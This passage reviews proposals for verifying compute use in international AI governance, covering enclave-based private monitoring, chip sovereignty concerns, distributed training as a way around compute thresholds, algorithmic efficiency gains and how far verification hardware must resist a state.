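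In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z argues that oversight doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. Software inside an enclave would send every request through a safety filter and publish only a summary of its work. The auditor would check that the right software is running, without seeing the chats. An outside group could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

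*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes limiting monitoring to a plan that the monitor and the monitored party both sign. The plan sets out what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model inside an enclave carries out the plan and never evaluates a query outside it. If the monitor wants to look for something else, both parties have to sign again.

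Critics reply that monitoring that protects privacy could easily be changed into monitoring that destroys it, and that agencies that want invasive monitoring will exploit the private kind to get it. They compare private monitoring to online age checks, which officials present as harmless, and to secure boot, which companies have used to restrict what people can do with their own devices.

Better cryptography can't fully answer this objection. Requiring two signatures protects people only if they can refuse to sign, and a law could make signing a condition of using the service. An enclave would make a change of scope visible, since new software has a new measurement, but it could not prevent the change. Restricting every new GPU to approved software, much as phones run only approved apps, would ease the completeness problem by leaving far less hidden computing to look for. But it would also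 strengthen the objection, because whoever approved the software would have enormous power.

The risk of surveillance depends on how the hardware is used. Private testing involves an evaluator's prompts and no users' chats, so it poses little risk. Compute verification can rely on totals that reveal almost nothing about individuals, although detailed readings are riskier. Gloria Z cites an attack that used a processor's performance counters to extract secrets from an enclave. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the imprecision of power sensors can be an advantage because they leak less. The critics' case is strongest against systems that monitor how people use finished models.

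### Hardware controlled from abroad

Chips that need another country's permission to run give that country power over their owners. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, even though the engineering requires only R&D. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has no power to switch off a reactor remotely. Ansari also quotes FlexHEG's designers, who thought fully automatic enforcement on the chip was "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

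In response, the designers propose sharing control of the chips among several governments. Ansari rates the strictest version, in which all parties must sign before a training run can start, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or decided who should hold the keys or what should happen if one government doesn't respond.

Gloria Z considers the chips' secret keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, because everyone has to trust the chip makers with them. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Open-source roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would at least let other countries inspect the design, and some commercial products already use such designs. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that checking the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip would destroy the chip.

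The Oxford report therefore prefers simpler devices outside the AI chip, which rival states could make together in older factories and then test. This is the more convincing reply to the sovereignty objection, because a government would be accepting a device that it helped to build and that only reports on the government's computers, without needing the power to turn them off.

Military computers are harder still to verify because their location may be secret. The report speculatively suggests putting them in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware, and then the owner could take the container anywhere as long as it kept sending reports. The sensors that guard the container could reveal its location, since a rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out where the container is from exactly when the sensors registered it. Shielding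 and less precise sensors would reduce this risk.

### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors who look for large data centres will miss a model trained across many small sites linked by the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a well-funded developer who trains for up to two years and keeps every site within the strictest proposed registration limit, the equivalent of 16 H100s. The table shows the estimated hardware cost.

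| Training compute | Rule with this threshold | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A proposed international ban | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

These figures come from a simulation. The largest published run using this family of methods trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on smaller experiments, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the figures for the largest runs are the least certain.

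A developer who passes a threshold in this way also gets a worse model for the same amount of computing. Rahman adjusts for two kinds of loss:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η accounts for the loss from splitting up the work, and χ for the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of compute, which happens because each site has limited memory. In the 10²⁶ case, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21. The developer performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match 10²⁶ in a single data centre, and the resulting model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ in a single data centre. Rahman thinks χ overstates the loss when the model is only slightly too small. Even so, distributed training looks like a much greater threat to a strict treaty with a low limit than to a law aimed at the most advanced models.

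Splitting up a training run takes more chips and more staff, and both leave traces. Rahman recommends a registry of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and registration limits based on memory as well as speed. Rahman rates the registry highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, but expects whistleblower programmes to achieve little against states. Many existing chips can't support the location checks, so this gap in coverage would last as long as those chips remained useful.

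Ansari cites a more fundamental objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. Rahman's results suggest that this overstates the problem, at least for now, because a large run still needs specialised chips from a few manufacturers. They also show that a verifier cannot rely on finding buildings alone. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside, so a verifier would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

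### When the same ability needs less compute

Measuring compute is useful only if compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Ansari describes several ways developers can weaken this link. They can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or improve it through fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. If a rule applies only to released models, they can also get around it by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its output to train a smaller one that falls below the rule's compute threshold.

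Better algorithms weaken the link further. Rahman uses an earlier estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become about three times as efficient each year. Ansari expects on-chip mechanisms to take at least five and a half years to become widespread. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate for that long, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 2.4 × 10²³. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation could train it in about 14 months. Progress may slow, but Anthropic says algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which gives little reason to expect a slowdown. On-chip meters may therefore arrive too late to keep today's most worrying abilities out of reach, though they could still help regulators follow the largest training runs.

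Experts disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading has to fall as algorithms improve. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it singles out only the few most advanced models as the compute used for frontier models keeps growing. Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared have a fixed cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

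Ansari proposes to keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do. Adding those tests would make private testing, the more mature technology, more important. But evaluators can test only the models they know about, so a regulator would still need a way to find secret training runs.

### Whether the hardware must withstand a state

O'Gara and colleagues want hardware that can resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari considers perfect protection unnecessary. In Ansari's view, hardware used to check companies and criminal groups only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against a state, tampering only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspection. Ansari argues that not even a state could afford to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a flaw planted at the factory,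 which would affect every chip.

The argument about cost works for attacks that alter each chip, but not for stolen keys. TEE.fail showed that one stolen key can be enough and may leave no trace in the attestation, so inspectors would have to find evidence elsewhere. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations alone are probably not enough against a state that controls the data centre, and that outside measurements, such as power readings, would be harder to manipulate. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests running several systems with separate roots of trust, because a state might steal one key but would find it much harder to defeat every system without being detected.

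Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for verifying AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one as possible guides for AI. Ansari points out that radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border, while chips give off no such signal, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework Ansari cites, combines short-notice inspections, attestation, continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips for testing at its highest level of assurance. It describes its highest levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

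The weaker standard also depends on deterrence. Suppose a state gains *G* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if someone does. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating doesn't pay on average when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a chance of detection above 50% is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power may see the gain as so large that almost no penalty would deter it. Probable detection is too weak a standard for such a government, especially if detection comes after the training run has finished.

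How much certainty a verifier needs also depends on the limit it is enforcing. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of the computing. The hidden computing would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four months but take more than three years to reach 10²⁵. Accounting for 99% of the work at that site might therefore be enough for the EU threshold, but not for the strictest treaty proposal. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves the required level of certainty to negotiators, who would have to weigh it against cost, security, delays and slower computing.
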